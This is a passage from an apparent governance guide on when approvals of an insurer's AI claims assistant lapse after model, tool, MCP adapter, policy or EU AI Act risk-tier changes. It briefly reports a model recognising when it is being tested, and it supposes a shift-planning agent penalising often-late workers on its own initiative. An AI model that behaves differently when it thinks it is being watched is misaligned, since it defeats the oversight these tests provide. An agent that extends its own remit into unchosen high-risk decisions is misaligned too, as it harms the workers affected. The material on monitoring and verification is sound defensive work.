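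The committee can choose the margin by working out how many more wrong decisions it would allow. At 400 claims a day, a loss of 2 points means eight more wrong drafts. If officers catch three-quarters of them, two more wrong decisions go out each day. If that is too many, the margin should be smaller and the test larger.

The margin has to be set before anyone sees the interval, because anyone who has seen it will be tempted to choose 2 points over 1. Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. A version that is exactly 2 points worse has about a 2.5% chance of passing a 2-point test once, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent tests. If engineers keep rewording a prompt until it passes, the final version should have to pass again on cases they haven't used.

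Small losses can also add up. Six successive versions could each lose half a point of accuracy and still pass, leaving the assistant 3 points less accurate than the version the committee approved. The insurer should therefore also compare each new version with the original. To do this, it has to save the original's answers before that model is retired, because it can't run the model afterward.

#### Groups of claims and severe errors

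The overall figure can hide a much worse result on one group of claims. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 claims have handwritten estimates. On these, the new version gets 15 wrong that the old version got right, and 3 right that the old version got wrong. Its accuracy is therefore 6 points lower, with an interval from about −10 to −2. On the other 1,800 claims it loses 35 and gains 37, so it does slightly better than the old version. The committee could approve it for printed estimates only.

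Chishti and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for each risk category, though they admit they chose their own by intuition. In their small trial with several Claude models, code for logins and databases stayed fairly stable from version to version, while output that had to follow a strict format changed more. One model wrapped its answers in extra data, which could break a program that reads them.

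Small groups need more cases than a random sample provides. With 200 claims, ten changed answers split evenly between losses and gains would give an interval of about ±3 points, so even a version with no measured net loss would fail a 2-point margin. The insurer can add closed claims from the groups that matter most and leave those added claims out of the overall figure.

Severe errors should be counted separately, because one payment to a stranger's account is worse than several clumsy letters. If the new version makes no severe errors in 2,000 cases, the true rate could still be about 0.15%, by the 3 ÷ n rule used for rechecked payments. At 400 claims a day, that would be three severe errors in a five-day week. A test of this size therefore can't justify removing the checks on account numbers.

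*RADE* also suggests measuring how often an update changes the type of outcome, such as answering a request or referring it to a person. For the insurer, this would be the share of claims that switch between being paid, refused and referred. Measuring this takes little work because nobody has to decide which version was right. But it would miss a payment that dropped from $4,800 to $4,300, so it can only supplement the marking.

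#### Shadow run and staged release

Closed claims have two weaknesses. They come from the past, and officers settled many of them after reading the old version's draft, so the "right" answers may favour that version. In a shadow run, officers decide live claims as usual, and a second group marks both versions' drafts without knowing which version produced each one.

A shadow run also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested, because the live claims it processes are ordinary work. According to the GPT-6.2 safety report, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did.

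The insurer might then give the new version a random 5% of its 400 daily claims for two weeks, and increase the share if nothing goes wrong. If the insurer found a fault and needed a day to switch back, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the fault would affect about 20 drafts during that day instead of 400.

The whole procedure has to fit into the notice period. One week for the closed claims, two for the shadow run and three for the staged release add up to 42 days, which leaves 18 of the 60 that Anthropic guarantees. That isn't enough to start again after a failure. A preview model can be withdrawn with two weeks' notice, which is too short for the procedure, so the committee shouldn't approve one for payments. It should also decide beforehand what happens if no replacement passes in time. Officers would probably have to write the letters themselves.

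It is hard to do well at keeping the old version just for the claims that the new one handles badly. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This fixed some errors but also discarded correct answers from the new model, and only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain. A simple rule, such as keeping handwritten estimates on the old version, is easier to check, but it works only until the old version shuts down.

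### Decisions approved before the change

When the insurer switches versions, officers will already have approved some letters and payments that haven't gone out yet. An approval still stands if the officer read the exact letter and checked it against the file, and if ordinary software sends the stored letter and payment request. If the model writes the payment request after the officer has approved the letter, the new version might write it differently. The check at dispatch would stop a request that didn't match the approved one, but it is better not to involve the model again after approval.

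But officers don't always check everything. One might read a letter closely but accept the assistant's summary of six photographs because its summaries were 99% accurate in tests. Another might read 20 letters from a batch of 200 and approve the rest because of the same figure. These approvals rely partly on the model's measured reliability, so changing the model can undermine them in two ways.

The first is that the new version produces some of what the officer approved. If the assistant had written only 120 of the 200 letters when the insurer switched, the figure wouldn't apply to the other 80, and the approval shouldn't cover them. The head of claims' standing approval for towing refunds has the same problem, because every future refund will come from the new version. The insurer should pause the standing approval until the new version has inherited the system approval for that task.

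The other is that the change reveals a fault in the old version. The 120 finished letters came from the model that the officer relied on, so a routine replacement doesn't affect them. But suppose the insurer withdraws the old version because it agreed too readily with claimants' accounts of their accidents. The 99% figure is then unreliable, and the insurer should recheck any unsent letter whose approval depended on it. Even a routine comparison can reveal such a fault. If the old version made the same mistake, such as misreading photographs, in many of the 40 cases that the new version gained, the insurer should recheck pending approvals that relied on the old version's reading of photographs.

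The insurer can apply these rules only if it knows what each officer relied on. The approval record could include a field for this, with choices such as "checked against the original documents" and "relied on the assistant's summary". If the officer checked the originals, software can ignore the model version at dispatch, as in the $4,800 payment. If the officer relied on the summary, software should check that the version that wrote it has no reported fault. Some officers will claim to have checked more than they did. If the test requests with deliberate errors show that an officer often misses them, the insurer would be wise to treat that officer's approvals as relying on the model.

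## Changes to tools, adapters and connected systems

An approved payment passes through an adapter before it reaches the bank. The insurer's engineers, the adapter's supplier or the bank can change what happens to it on the way without changing the tool's name or the request.

### What can change behind the same name

The table lists seven such changes. In the last column, "yes" applies only to the tool that changed, so the committee can stop payments through a changed adapter and still let the assistant draft letters.

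| What changes | Example at the insurer | Ends pending decision approvals? | Ends the system approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | New text tells the model when to use the towing-refund tool | No | Only if the assistant fails a repeat of its tests |
| Input format | The payment tool gains an optional field for a second payee | No, if the request still means the same | Yes, if the tool can now do more |
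| Default values | Payments with no stated speed now go out instantly | Yes, if the request leaves the field out | Yes, if requests rely on the default |
| Destination | Requests go to a different bank | Yes | Yes |
| Permissions | The adapter can now edit payees' details as well as pay them | No | Yes, if the permissions are wider |
| Retry behaviour | The adapter sends a payment again if the bank doesn't answer | Yes, unless the bank rejects duplicates | Yes, unless the bank rejects duplicates |
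| Service behind the adapter | The bank replaces its payment system | Yes, unless a test shows the same effect | Only if the new service fails the tests |

The model reads a tool's description when deciding what to do next, so the insurer should treat a new description like an edit to the prompt. The new description doesn't affect a payment already in the queue.

The record of the $4,800 payment includes the adapter's digest, so any new version of the adapter stops the payment, even if the approval is still valid according to the table. The insurer can avoid most of these stops by letting the old adapter finish the queued payments before the new one takes over. Otherwise, an engineer who didn't make the change can confirm what kind of change it is, and the software can then release the payment without going back to the officer.

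### The Model Context Protocol

Many companies connect models to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A program called a server offers the tools, and the application that runs the model, called the client, requests a list of them. Each tool's definition includes a name, a description and an input format, which lists the fields the tool accepts. It can also include annotations, such as a label for tools that only read data. The model chooses a tool and fills in the fields, and the client sends the request to the server.

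These definitions change often. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors, which link the two assistants to outside services, from mid-May to the end of June 2026. In that time, 931 (37%) changed. Developers altered the inputs of 664 tools, 50 connectors moved to different network addresses, and 12 tools went from only reading data to being able to change it. PromptArmor sells monitoring for such changes, so it benefits from alarming figures. But *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a research benchmark, also found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1% by the latest versions of the servers it studied.

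The protocol's current specification, from July 2026, has two ways to keep the client's list of tools up to date. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says that servers that support change notices should send one to clients that have requested them. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires the server to state how long a client can treat the list as fresh, but this is only a hint, and the tools may change sooner. Both lead the client to fetch the new list, but neither makes it check with anyone whether the changed tool is still acceptable.

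According to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004*, a proposal to add digest pinning to the protocol was still open on 1 May 2026. The published list of changes for the July revision doesn't mention it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found no tool definitions in any of the 72,606 version records in the public registry of MCP servers. Anyone who wants to compare a tool with the version they approved therefore has to save the approved definition themselves.

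### What clients do after a change

The applications that connect to these servers handle changes differently:

- ChatGPT workspaces: OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes a "frozen" snapshot of the tools that an administrator approved. Later changes wait until an administrator refreshes the list, sees the differences and publishes the update. New actions start switched off. If the live tool no longer matches the snapshot, requests may fail, but ChatGPT doesn't alert the administrator.
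- Public ChatGPT plugins: on OpenAI's forum, jbrodriguez, in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, asked why a new tool description hadn't reached users. The reply explained that a changed description, input format or tool list needs a new version and another review.
- Claude Code: when a change notice arrives, Anthropic's coding agent fetches the new list automatically. If that fails, it keeps the old one.
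- VS Code: VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* lets users of this code editor trust all of a server's tools at once. Users can clear their saved approvals by hand.
- GitLab: GitLab has one setting that approves all current and future tools from a server, and another that approves only the tools a user names.

In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) surveyed eight clients and security scanners. They found none that asks for approval again when a tool's input format widens, though they couldn't determine what two of them do. VS Code, for example, keeps an approval as long as the tool's identifier stays the same.

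GitLab's broader setting also approves tools that nobody has written yet, so the insurer shouldn't use it for anything connected to payments. Approving tools by name is better, but approval of "send_payment" would still apply if the tool later changed.

### Pinning, comparison and re-approval

A client can pin a tool by saving a digest of its definition and refusing to use the tool if the digest changes. This catches every change to the definition, including harmless ones. A looser rule accepts any backward-compatible version, meaning one that still works with old requests. That keeps the software running, but it lets a tool gain new abilities under an old approval.

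Ameur and colleagues give the example of Desktop Commander, which lets a model run commands on a computer. One of its tools accepted a command and a time limit. The next version also let the model choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old request still worked, but someone who had approved certain commands for one shell could no longer be sure what those commands would do, because the model could run them in another.

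Their own rule compares what the two versions accept:

1. Stop the tool if the server's identity has changed, or if an annotation now indicates more risk, such as a tool that is no longer read-only.
2. Carry on if the input format is identical.
3. Stop if the format is too complex to compare reliably.
4. Otherwise, compare the fields. Stop if there is a new one, if an existing one accepts new values or has become optional, or if a default has changed. Skip any field that the client's owner has marked as harmless, such as a page number.
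5. If nothing has widened, carry on and record the new version.

Making a field compulsory can pass this test because, although old requests may fail, the tool can't do anything new. A new tool description also passes, so the insurer would have to add its own rule that the assistant's tests be repeated when a description changes.

The researchers applied these rules to 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, in which 1,197 input formats changed between releases:

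| Rule | Requests for new approval |
|---|---|
| Pin the input format and the description | 2,004 |
| Pin the input format | 1,197 |
| Ask if the tool can do more (Ameur and colleagues) | 645 |
| Ask if old requests would break | 617 |

The last two rules prompt questions about equally often, but about different changes. The compatibility rule let through 412 changes that widened a tool. In at least 76 of the compatible changes, the developer added or widened a field that controls what the tool acts on, where data goes or how the action runs. The insurer can therefore get much better protection with about 5% more questions. The share could be quite different for its own tools, since 62 of the 84 changes that a first automatic screen flagged as serious came from just two of the 39 servers.

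The insurer must also decide who answers these questions. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* recommends that a colleague review a new tool integration, and that a technical lead and a business owner both approve a new category of tool. A tool that changes from reading data to writing it counts as a new category, even though it was already connected.

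### Changes that the definition doesn't show

A tool's definition can stay the same while the program behind it changes. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) sent the same request to two versions of a database tool in read-only mode. The older version changed the database anyway, and the newer one rejected the request.

They also sent the same request to two versions of GitHub's MCP server, asking each to create a repository and giving only its name. Version 1.4 made the repository private, while version 1.3 made it public. A request written for the newer version would therefore create a public repository if it reached the older one. This can happen while a company is updating its servers one by one, or after it returns to the earlier version. Rolling back an adapter is also a change, and the insurer has to check the payments still waiting in the queue.

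Waiting for approval makes such mismatches more likely. In another of Kim and Kang's tests, a model prepared requests that left out the recipient. The tool's default recipient changed while the requests waited for permission, and all 12 held requests went to the new recipient.

Kim and Kang then compared four ways to handle six pending requests after a version change. For three of the requests, the repository would still be private, and for the other three it would now be public.

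| Rule | Private repositories created | Public repositories created |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only the original version | 0 | 0 |
| Reject the new version for every request | 0 | 0 |
| Approve the new version for every request | 3 | 3 |
| Check what the new version does with each request | 3 | 0 |

The last rule gives the best result, but someone has to analyse the tool's code and describe how the tool handles each kind of request. Kim and Kang did this for four tools. Their descriptions covered 29 of 32 official releases without further work, and a person had to look at the other three.

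An easier precaution is to specify every setting in the request. When a request explicitly asked for a private repository, both versions created one. The insurer's payment requests should likewise state the currency, the speed and the account to debit, even where the current defaults are correct.

This doesn't help if the service behind the adapter changes. *ProbeID* (2026) sent identical test requests to 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools drifted, even though no server's recorded version changed. The insurer can run similar tests, for example by asking the bank's account-checking service each morning about five accounts whose owners it knows. An answer can also change because the data changed, so an engineer should investigate any difference before anyone ends the system's approval.

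### Checking the result against the approval

Some unwanted effects appear only when an action runs. Zhang and colleagues designed EffectMatch to compare an action's result with what someone approved. This is the program that caught the extra notification on invoice 4711.

The approver, or an application acting for them, first states the permitted changes. For the invoice there is one:

A = {invoice 4711 changes from pending to paid}

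The agent must not write this list, because it would then be setting the standard for its own work. EffectMatch binds the approval to its source, the current state of the task, the version of the plan, the adapter, the policy, an expiry time and a single execution. For example, if the company blocks the vendor after the approval, the task's state has changed and the approval is no longer valid.

The program then checks every route by which the command could store or send data. It has to be able to monitor or block each one, and refuses to start if it can't classify a route. Next it runs the command in a database transaction, a group of changes that the database can still cancel. In the example, the table's automatic rule, called a trigger, adds the notification, so the actual changes are:

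E = {invoice 4711 changes from pending to paid; a new notification appears}

There are three possible verdicts:

- Exact: the program has a complete record of the changes, and E equals A. The changes can become permanent, and work that depends on them can start.
- Diverged: the record is complete, but E differs from A. Invoice 4711 gets this verdict, so the database cancels both changes.
- Indeterminate: the program can't establish that its record is complete. This happens if a remote payment service accepts a request but its reply gets lost. Dependent work stays blocked, and the program doesn't send the payment again.

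EffectMatch saves the outcome, so a program that restarts after a crash can't mistake an uncertain payment for a successful one.

A mismatched change is easy to cancel in a database, but many services make a change permanent as soon as they accept the request. For some of these services, EffectMatch can control every request through a single gateway, build each one from the approved list and prevent duplicates. For others, it can only limit the requests that pass through it and inspect the result afterwards. Either way, it can stop later steps but can't undo the effect. The insurer's claims database could allow cancellation, while its bank would at best allow control through a single gateway.

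#### The tests

Zhang and colleagues ran 206 public tasks from shopping, customer support and travel three times each. EffectMatch accepted all 618 correct runs. The researchers then introduced faults by either leaving out a change or making it twice. For each type of fault, software that cancelled changes only after an error message kept 138 wrong results, while EffectMatch kept none. The expected results came from earlier correct runs, which a company wouldn't have for a new task.

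The smaller test is closer to real use. For its 12 tasks, the researchers worked out the correct results beforehand from the request, the starting data and the business rules. EffectMatch rejected every faulty result across 39 combinations of task and fault.

Another test shows that even careful review beforehand can't replace checking an action's results. The researchers prepared 38 pairs of actions that looked identical beforehand, but one action in each pair had a hidden extra effect. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the proposals, approving both actions in 8 pairs and rejecting both in the other 30, so it accepted 8 hidden effects and blocked 30 harmless actions. Checking the results distinguished the two actions in every pair.

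#### The restricted set-up

These guarantees depend on a tightly controlled system. In PostgreSQL, a common database program, someone must register the tables, triggers and functions that the action can reach. EffectMatch does not run if it finds an unregistered function, an unsupported extension or a reachable link to an outside database. Separate controls must restrict network access, and administrators must not change functions or access rights during the action.

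The program checks these conditions again just before it saves the changes. In one test, the researchers granted an extra permission after the first check. The second check stopped all 20 runs, but when the program reused the first result, all 20 went through. Checking the routes added about 15 milliseconds to an action, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. It is harder to register everything in a claims database that engineers have extended for years, and to list the permitted changes for each kind of action.

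### Systems that use each other's output

A system can also become unsafe because another system sends it different data. CERRE's hospital example has four AI systems from different suppliers. System A produces a surgical risk score, which System B uses to recommend doses of anaesthetic and System C uses to set alarms on the ward. System D uses C's predictions to help allocate beds. A new version of A's score could delay the alarms.

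After the supplier recalibrates A, both B and C may receive scores outside the range on which their suppliers validated them, although nobody has changed either system.

A more accurate score can do harm because the other systems were adjusted to the old one. Suppose A used to overestimate the risk for a group of 80-year-olds, so C gave them sensitive alarms. The new version of A correctly puts them in a lower risk class, and C gives them looser alarms. But C's supplier tested the looser alarms on the patients the old version put in the lower class, who may have been much younger.

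CERRE considers the update unlikely to be a substantial modification of A under the EU AI Act, and nobody has modified B or C. If each system were assessed separately, all three approvals would therefore stand, even if the combination had become more dangerous. CERRE points to the Act's rules on suppliers' responsibilities and on monitoring after sale, but finds it unclear how to divide responsibility in such a chain.

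The hospital should treat the approvals of B and C as covering only the old scores. It could run both versions of A, showing doctors the new score and sending the old one to B and C until their suppliers have tested them with the new score. If C's predictions then change, D needs testing too.

### Keeping a dependency list

To do this, the hospital has to know which systems use A's scores. The insurer's list could begin like this:

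| Component | Owner | Who relies on it | What they rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate reader | Claims IT | Assistant, fraud score | Correct totals from printed forms |
| Fraud score | Fraud team | Assistant, investigators | A score of 3 or more means "refer" |
| Account-checking service | Bank | Payment adapter | The name of the account's owner |
| Payment adapter | Payments team | Officers' approvals, towing refunds | One payment per request, at the stated speed |

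The estimate reader affects the investigators through the fraud score, although they never use it directly. The insurer can keep the list and use it as follows:

1. Compile the list from network logs and access settings, then ask each owner to correct it. People forget connections, especially ones that a former colleague set up.
2. For each connection, record the fields in use, the range of values that the receiving system was tested on, and the approvals that depend on it. Name a person to notify and a deputy.
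3. Save the current tool definitions and the answers to a fixed set of test requests. Compare them every day for outside services, whose owners may not announce changes.
4. Before a planned change, have the component's owner notify everyone who relies on it, directly or through another system. The notice should state what will change, how the output may shift, when it will happen and how to try the new version.
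5. Have each recipient answer "unaffected", "test first" or "stop". If nobody answers, ask the deputy. For anything that leads to a payment, silence means that the old version stays in use.
6. If a test shows that a receiving system's own output has shifted, its owner sends a notice to the next systems in the chain.
7. On the day of the change, hold the pending approvals that relied on the old component until someone has applied the rules for that kind of change.
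8. Every three months, compare the list with the logs again.

When an approver doesn't respond, AWS allows automatic approval of low-risk changes and a backup approver for riskier ones. Automatic approval is reasonable for a new logo on the staff dashboard but not for a change to the fraud score, because the people who haven't responded may be the only ones who know that a score of 3 sends a claim to an investigator.

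The notice period should be long enough for the slowest recipient to finish testing. The Model Context Protocol now guarantees at least twelve months between deprecating a protocol feature and removing it, but this doesn't bind the companies that run individual servers. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, the share of remote servers that still worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. The list should therefore also state what staff will do if a component suddenly stops working, such as checking an account's owner by telephone.

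## Changes to the policy, the purpose or the risk tier

An approval can go out of date even if nobody changes the claim file, the letter, the model or the tools. The insurer may adopt a new rule, or the officer who approved a payment may lose the authority to do so. Staff may also start using the assistant for work that the risk committee never considered.

### The old rule or the new one

Suppose an officer approves the $4,800 payment at 2 p.m. under version 12 of the claims authority policy, which lets one officer approve amounts below $5,000. Version 13 takes effect at 5 p.m. and lowers the limit to $3,000. The payment reaches the front of the queue at 6 p.m., and the software needs a rule for which version governs it.

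The argument for version 12 is mainly about fairness. The claimant did nothing to cause the change, and someone with an identical claim whose payment went out at 4 p.m. already has the money. The officer followed the rule that applied at the time. If every new rule reopened pending decisions, anyone who could change the policy could do so to delay a particular payment.

The case for version 13 depends on why the insurer changed the rule. If it found fraud in payments between $3,000 and $5,000, it may pay some of the same fraudsters by clearing the queue under the old limit. Officers might also rush approvals in the last hours before a change. Some new rules leave the insurer no choice. If a law forbids payments to a certain company from 5 p.m., a payment at 6 p.m. breaks that law even if the officer approved it before 5 p.m.

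The answer therefore depends on the kind of rule:

| New rule | Version that should govern a pending payment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A law forbids payments to a certain repair chain | The new one | The payment would be illegal |
| The insurer cuts its cover for car hire from 14 days to 10 | The one in the customer's contract | The customer paid for 14 days |
| The limit for one officer falls from $5,000 to $3,000 | Usually the new one | A second signature protects the insurer without changing what the claimant receives |
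| The limit for one officer rises from $5,000 to $6,000 | The old one, for approvals already given | An officer who approved $5,500 alone had no authority to do so, and has to approve it again |

The third row includes "usually" because the reviews can take too long. If 20 pending payments fall between the two limits, senior colleagues can review them in 3.3 hours at ten minutes each. After a hailstorm there might be 600, which would take 100 hours. The insurer might then let the old approvals stand and check a sample, unless it changed the limit because of fraud.

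### Transition clauses

A transition clause is the part of a new rule that settles this question in advance. It should state when the new version starts, which event determines the version (the accident, the approval or the payment), and what happens to approvals already given. The insurer's clause could read: "Version 13 applies to every payment sent from 5 p.m. on 2 December. If one officer approved $3,000 or more under version 12, the payment needs a second signature."

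The EU AI Act, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, contains several kinds of transition clause:

- No exemption: the Act's bans apply to old systems as well as new ones. Bans that legislators added in July 2026 took effect on 2 December, less than five months later.
- A grace period: providers whose systems were already generating images, text or other content before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking it as the law requires.
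- An exemption until something changes: most high-risk systems already in use when the rules start can continue as before until their design changes significantly.
- An exemption with an end date: high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody changes them.

The insurer can choose among the same options for each new rule, but an urgent prohibition should always follow the first.

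### When neither version applies

A badly written clause can leave a gap between versions. Suppose version 12 covers claims registered before 1 December and version 13 covers accidents on or after 1 December. Neither version covers a claim registered on 3 December for an accident on 28 November.

Bhadane and colleagues' program selects a version only if its date, transition rule and scope all fit. If no version fits, the program pauses the action until someone settles which rule applies. It doesn't refer the case to a senior approver, as it would if an officer lacked authority. That makes sense for the insurer, because a senior claims officer can approve a larger amount but can't decide what the policy means. The policy's owner has to do that, preferably by correcting the clause for everyone.

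The program refuses outright only those actions that nobody may take. Bhadane and colleagues give the example of starting cover in a class of insurance that the insurer hasn't filed, which even senior staff can't authorize.

Before publishing a clause, the insurer can find most gaps by running last year's claims, with their dates shifted, through both versions. Any claim that matches neither version, or both, shows where the wording needs work.

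### Finding the approvals that a new rule affects

Each approval record names the policy version, so the software can list the approvals that cite version 12 and haven't yet led to a payment. It can then pick out those from $3,000 up to $5,000. The search should include standing approvals and any record that doesn't name a version.

But this search fails if the new rule concerns a fact that the old one ignored. Suppose version 13 also requires a senior colleague for claims on cars more than 15 years old. Version 12 didn't depend on age, so the approval records don't contain it. The insurer has to run every pending claim through the new version instead. When the records may lack a relevant fact, Bhadane and colleagues recommend ending more approvals than necessary or asking a person to review them.

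A claim can also move from one policy version to another when neither version has changed. If the accident date determines which version applies and a clerk corrects that date from 30 November to 1 December, the approval may have relied on the wrong version. The software should treat the correction as a relevant change, even though it doesn't affect the amount.

### Whether the approver had the authority

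Permission to use a tool is different from authority to make a decision with it. Bhadane and colleagues illustrate this with file 8871, the commercial property application in which an agent condensed three exceptions to the guidelines into "one material issue". The property and its contents have an insured value of $8.2 million, which the rules require a senior underwriter to approve.

| Event | Check of tool access | Check of authority and current facts |
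|---|---|---|
| A junior underwriter approves, relying on the agent's summary | A review exists, and the user may use the tool | The junior lacks authority at $8.2 million; a senior must decide |
| A senior underwriter reviews all three exceptions and approves | An approval exists | The approval is valid for the file as it stands |
| An inspector reports a fourth exception | The approval still exists | The approval is stale |
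| The agent asks to start the cover | The request is valid and has an approval | The cover waits for a new decision |

The junior's approval was never valid, so it needed a different approver. The senior's approval was valid until the inspection, and the same senior can reconsider it with the new facts. A program that checked only tool access could have started the cover on either approval. Bhadane and colleagues warn that a commitment made without authority may be discovered only at an audit, when it is too late to reverse.

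In this design, an approver's authority can depend on the amount at risk, the jurisdiction, the product, any delegation, and rules that keep certain duties separate. The record therefore includes the authority the approver claimed as well as their identity. The insurer should also keep old versions of its list of who may approve what, so that it can check the claimed authority against the version in force at the time of the approval.

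### Approvers who leave or lose their authority

The record for the $4,800 payment tells the software to stop if the officer no longer has authority when the payment is due to go out. This is a sensible default, because the software can't tell a retirement from a dismissal. What happens next should depend on the reason:

- Ordinary departure or change of role: a colleague with the same authority looks through the pending approvals and confirms them. If the officer has gone to work for a repair shop named in one of the files, the colleague should decide that claim from the beginning.
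- Errors or misconduct: all the officer's pending approvals end, and someone else rechecks recent payments as well.
- Planned end of a delegation: a senior colleague on holiday may let a deputy approve up to $10,000 for two weeks. What the deputy approved during those weeks should stand, because everyone knew that the delegation would end. The record needs the delegation's limits and dates so that the software can make this exception.
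- Faulty delegation: if the senior colleague could approve only $8,000, the deputy never had authority above that amount. Any such approval is invalid, like that of the junior underwriter.

Standing approvals need more attention because nobody checks the individual actions. If the head of claims leaves, the assistant could keep refunding towing fees with no one answerable for the rule. The successor should adopt the rule or end it, and until then an officer should approve each refund.

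### New purposes in the recruitment example

The retailer in CERRE's example bought a tool whose supplier had assessed it for ranking outside applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The changes the retailer might make differ in how clearly they count as substantial modifications, the EU AI Act's term for unplanned changes that affect compliance or alter the purpose:

| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
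|---|---|
| The tool also judges existing staff for promotion | Yes, if the supplier didn't plan for it |
| The tool also analyses videos of candidates | Probably, if the supplier didn't plan for it |
| The tool ranks outside applicants for every job, not just entry-level ones | Disputed |
| HR staff lower the cut-off for the shortlist | Disputed |

Promotion is the clearest case because the Act lists recruitment and promotion as separate high-risk uses. CERRE considers a move from one listed use to another substantial. The retailer also feeds the tool attendance records and performance reviews, which the supplier never tested it on.

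Video analysis for outside applicants stays within the same listed use, evaluating candidates. It may still need a new assessment, because a new kind of data brings new risks and the tool may no longer meet the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) note that the Act bans software that infers emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. They treat facial expressions and posture as biometric data. A new approval therefore could not make it lawful for the retailer's tool to mark employees down for looking unenthusiastic on video.

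Extending the tool to every job is harder to judge. CERRE considers the law ambiguous when a purpose expands within one listed use. A retailer could argue that the purpose hasn't changed because the tool does the same task with the same kind of data. But the Act's definition of purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use, and the supplier specified entry-level retail jobs. Ranking shop assistants well is poor evidence that the tool can rank accountants, so the retailer should at least test it on each new group of jobs.

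HR staff can lower the cut-off on the supplier's settings page, which suggests that the supplier expected customers to change it. But if the supplier tested the tool only with a cut-off of 70 points, it has no evidence about the people who would reach the shortlist at 50. Testing a range of cut-offs and documenting the tests would remove much of the doubt. CERRE notes that suppliers have a strategic choice between a broad initial assessment, which means more work for them, and a narrow one, which leaves more reassessment to whoever changes the system later.

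The insurer's assistant could also move into a high-risk use while its model, prompt and files stayed the same. The European Commission's draft classes pricing health insurance as a high-risk use, but not handling health insurance claims. This would happen if the insurer let the assistant summarise medical bills for claims officers, and underwriters then used the summaries to set customers' premiums.

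### How a general assistant drifts into high-risk work

In another of CERRE's examples, a company gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant without intending any high-risk use. HR staff use it to summarise CVs, and some also use it to compare candidates' skills and degrees systematically, but they still rank the candidates themselves. CERRE finds it unclear whether the company has changed the assistant's purpose. If the company instead builds a tool that sends CVs to the assistant and returns a ranked shortlist, it has clearly changed the purpose, even though the underlying model is the same.

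Under the European Commission's draft, software that only organises the contents of CVs in a searchable database can be exempt, while software that scores candidates or prepares a shortlist is high-risk. It is enough that the output appreciably influences the hiring decision, even if it doesn't determine who gets the job. By this standard, a list of an applicant's previous jobs is probably harmless, but a comparison presenting one applicant as stronger than another is much closer to an evaluation.

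Who then carries the provider's duties depends largely on how the supplier described the assistant:

- The supplier presents it as suitable for almost anything: under the European Commission's draft, the purpose includes high-risk uses unless the supplier consistently excludes them. The supplier is then the provider of a high-risk system, and the company is a "deployer", an organisation that uses one.
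- The supplier clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials: a company that adopts one anyway becomes the provider and has to carry out the conformity assessment. CERRE adds that the supplier is then free of the Act's usual duty to help a new provider with information and technical access, though a separate duty on suppliers of components may still apply.
- Staff drift into the use without anyone deciding on it: CERRE finds no clear answer and asks for guidance.

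The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks the draft guidelines may be hard for suppliers to meet, as many of them advertise their assistants for HR and recruitment. A sentence in the terms of service may not be enough to exclude those uses. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission was still collecting comments on them in July.

An agent can also enter a high-risk use on its own. Suppose a manager asks one to plan next month's shifts, and it reads the attendance records and gives the fewest hours to people who were often late. The Act's high-risk list includes allocating tasks on the basis of individual behaviour, but nobody chose to use the agent for that. CERRE points out that the rule on changed purposes fits such cases poorly because it assumes a deliberate choice.

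Comparing digests can't detect this kind of drift, since the software stays the same. The approval record should therefore name the decisions that the assistant must not influence, such as hiring, promotion and health insurance premiums. Each month, the company can then check a sample of requests from the departments that make those decisions. It can't rely on the supplier to do this, because suppliers often can't see how customers use their systems.

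### When the risk tier rises or falls

A use can move to a higher risk tier without a change of purpose. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year and can add new ones. An insurer's risk team can also reclassify automated claims processing after a series of complaints.

Existing approvals shouldn't carry over to the higher tier. The committee based them on evidence that seemed sufficient for a smaller harm, and it may never have asked, for instance, whether the assistant is less accurate for claimants who write in a second language. Standing approvals should end immediately, because they let the assistant act without case-by-case approval. Pending decisions should wait for an approver with the authority that the new tier requires.

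The system approval should also end, but only for the reclassified use. If a complete stop would leave claimants without money, the people responsible for the higher tier can grant a new temporary approval with extra checks, such as having two officers check every letter. Earlier test results can still support the new application where they provide evidence it requires.

A system's risk tier can also fall. CERRE notes that a substantial modification may take a system out of the high-risk class, and the European Commission can remove uses from the high-risk list under certain conditions. A provider can also claim an exemption for a system that performs limited tasks, such as preparing material for a person to assess, unless the system profiles people. According to the Commission's draft, the exemption lifts the high-risk duties, but the provider must still document its reasoning and register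 the system in an EU database. Authorities can request this documentation at any time and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

Adding a human reviewer isn't enough to lower a system's risk tier. Splitting the system into several harmless-looking parts doesn't lower it either, because the draft treats them as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about someone.

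When a use does move to a lower risk tier, the insurer can require fewer approvers for future decisions, run smaller tests on new versions and review the system less often. It should keep the records of decisions made under the higher tier, since claimants may still dispute those decisions. It should also keep the checks on account numbers and duplicate payments, which prevent errors in any tier.

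For payments that were waiting for a second signature, the insurer should obtain it anyway, or tell the first officer that no one else will approve the payment and ask them to approve it again. The first officer may have read the file less closely because a colleague was going to check it.

### Systems already in service

The July 2026 amendments changed Article 111(2) of the AI Act, which exempts existing high-risk systems. In the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, a system is exempt if it was on the market or in service before the high-risk rules start to apply, which for hiring tools is 2 December 2027. The Commission's draft guidelines from May still give the earlier cut-off of 2 August 2026.

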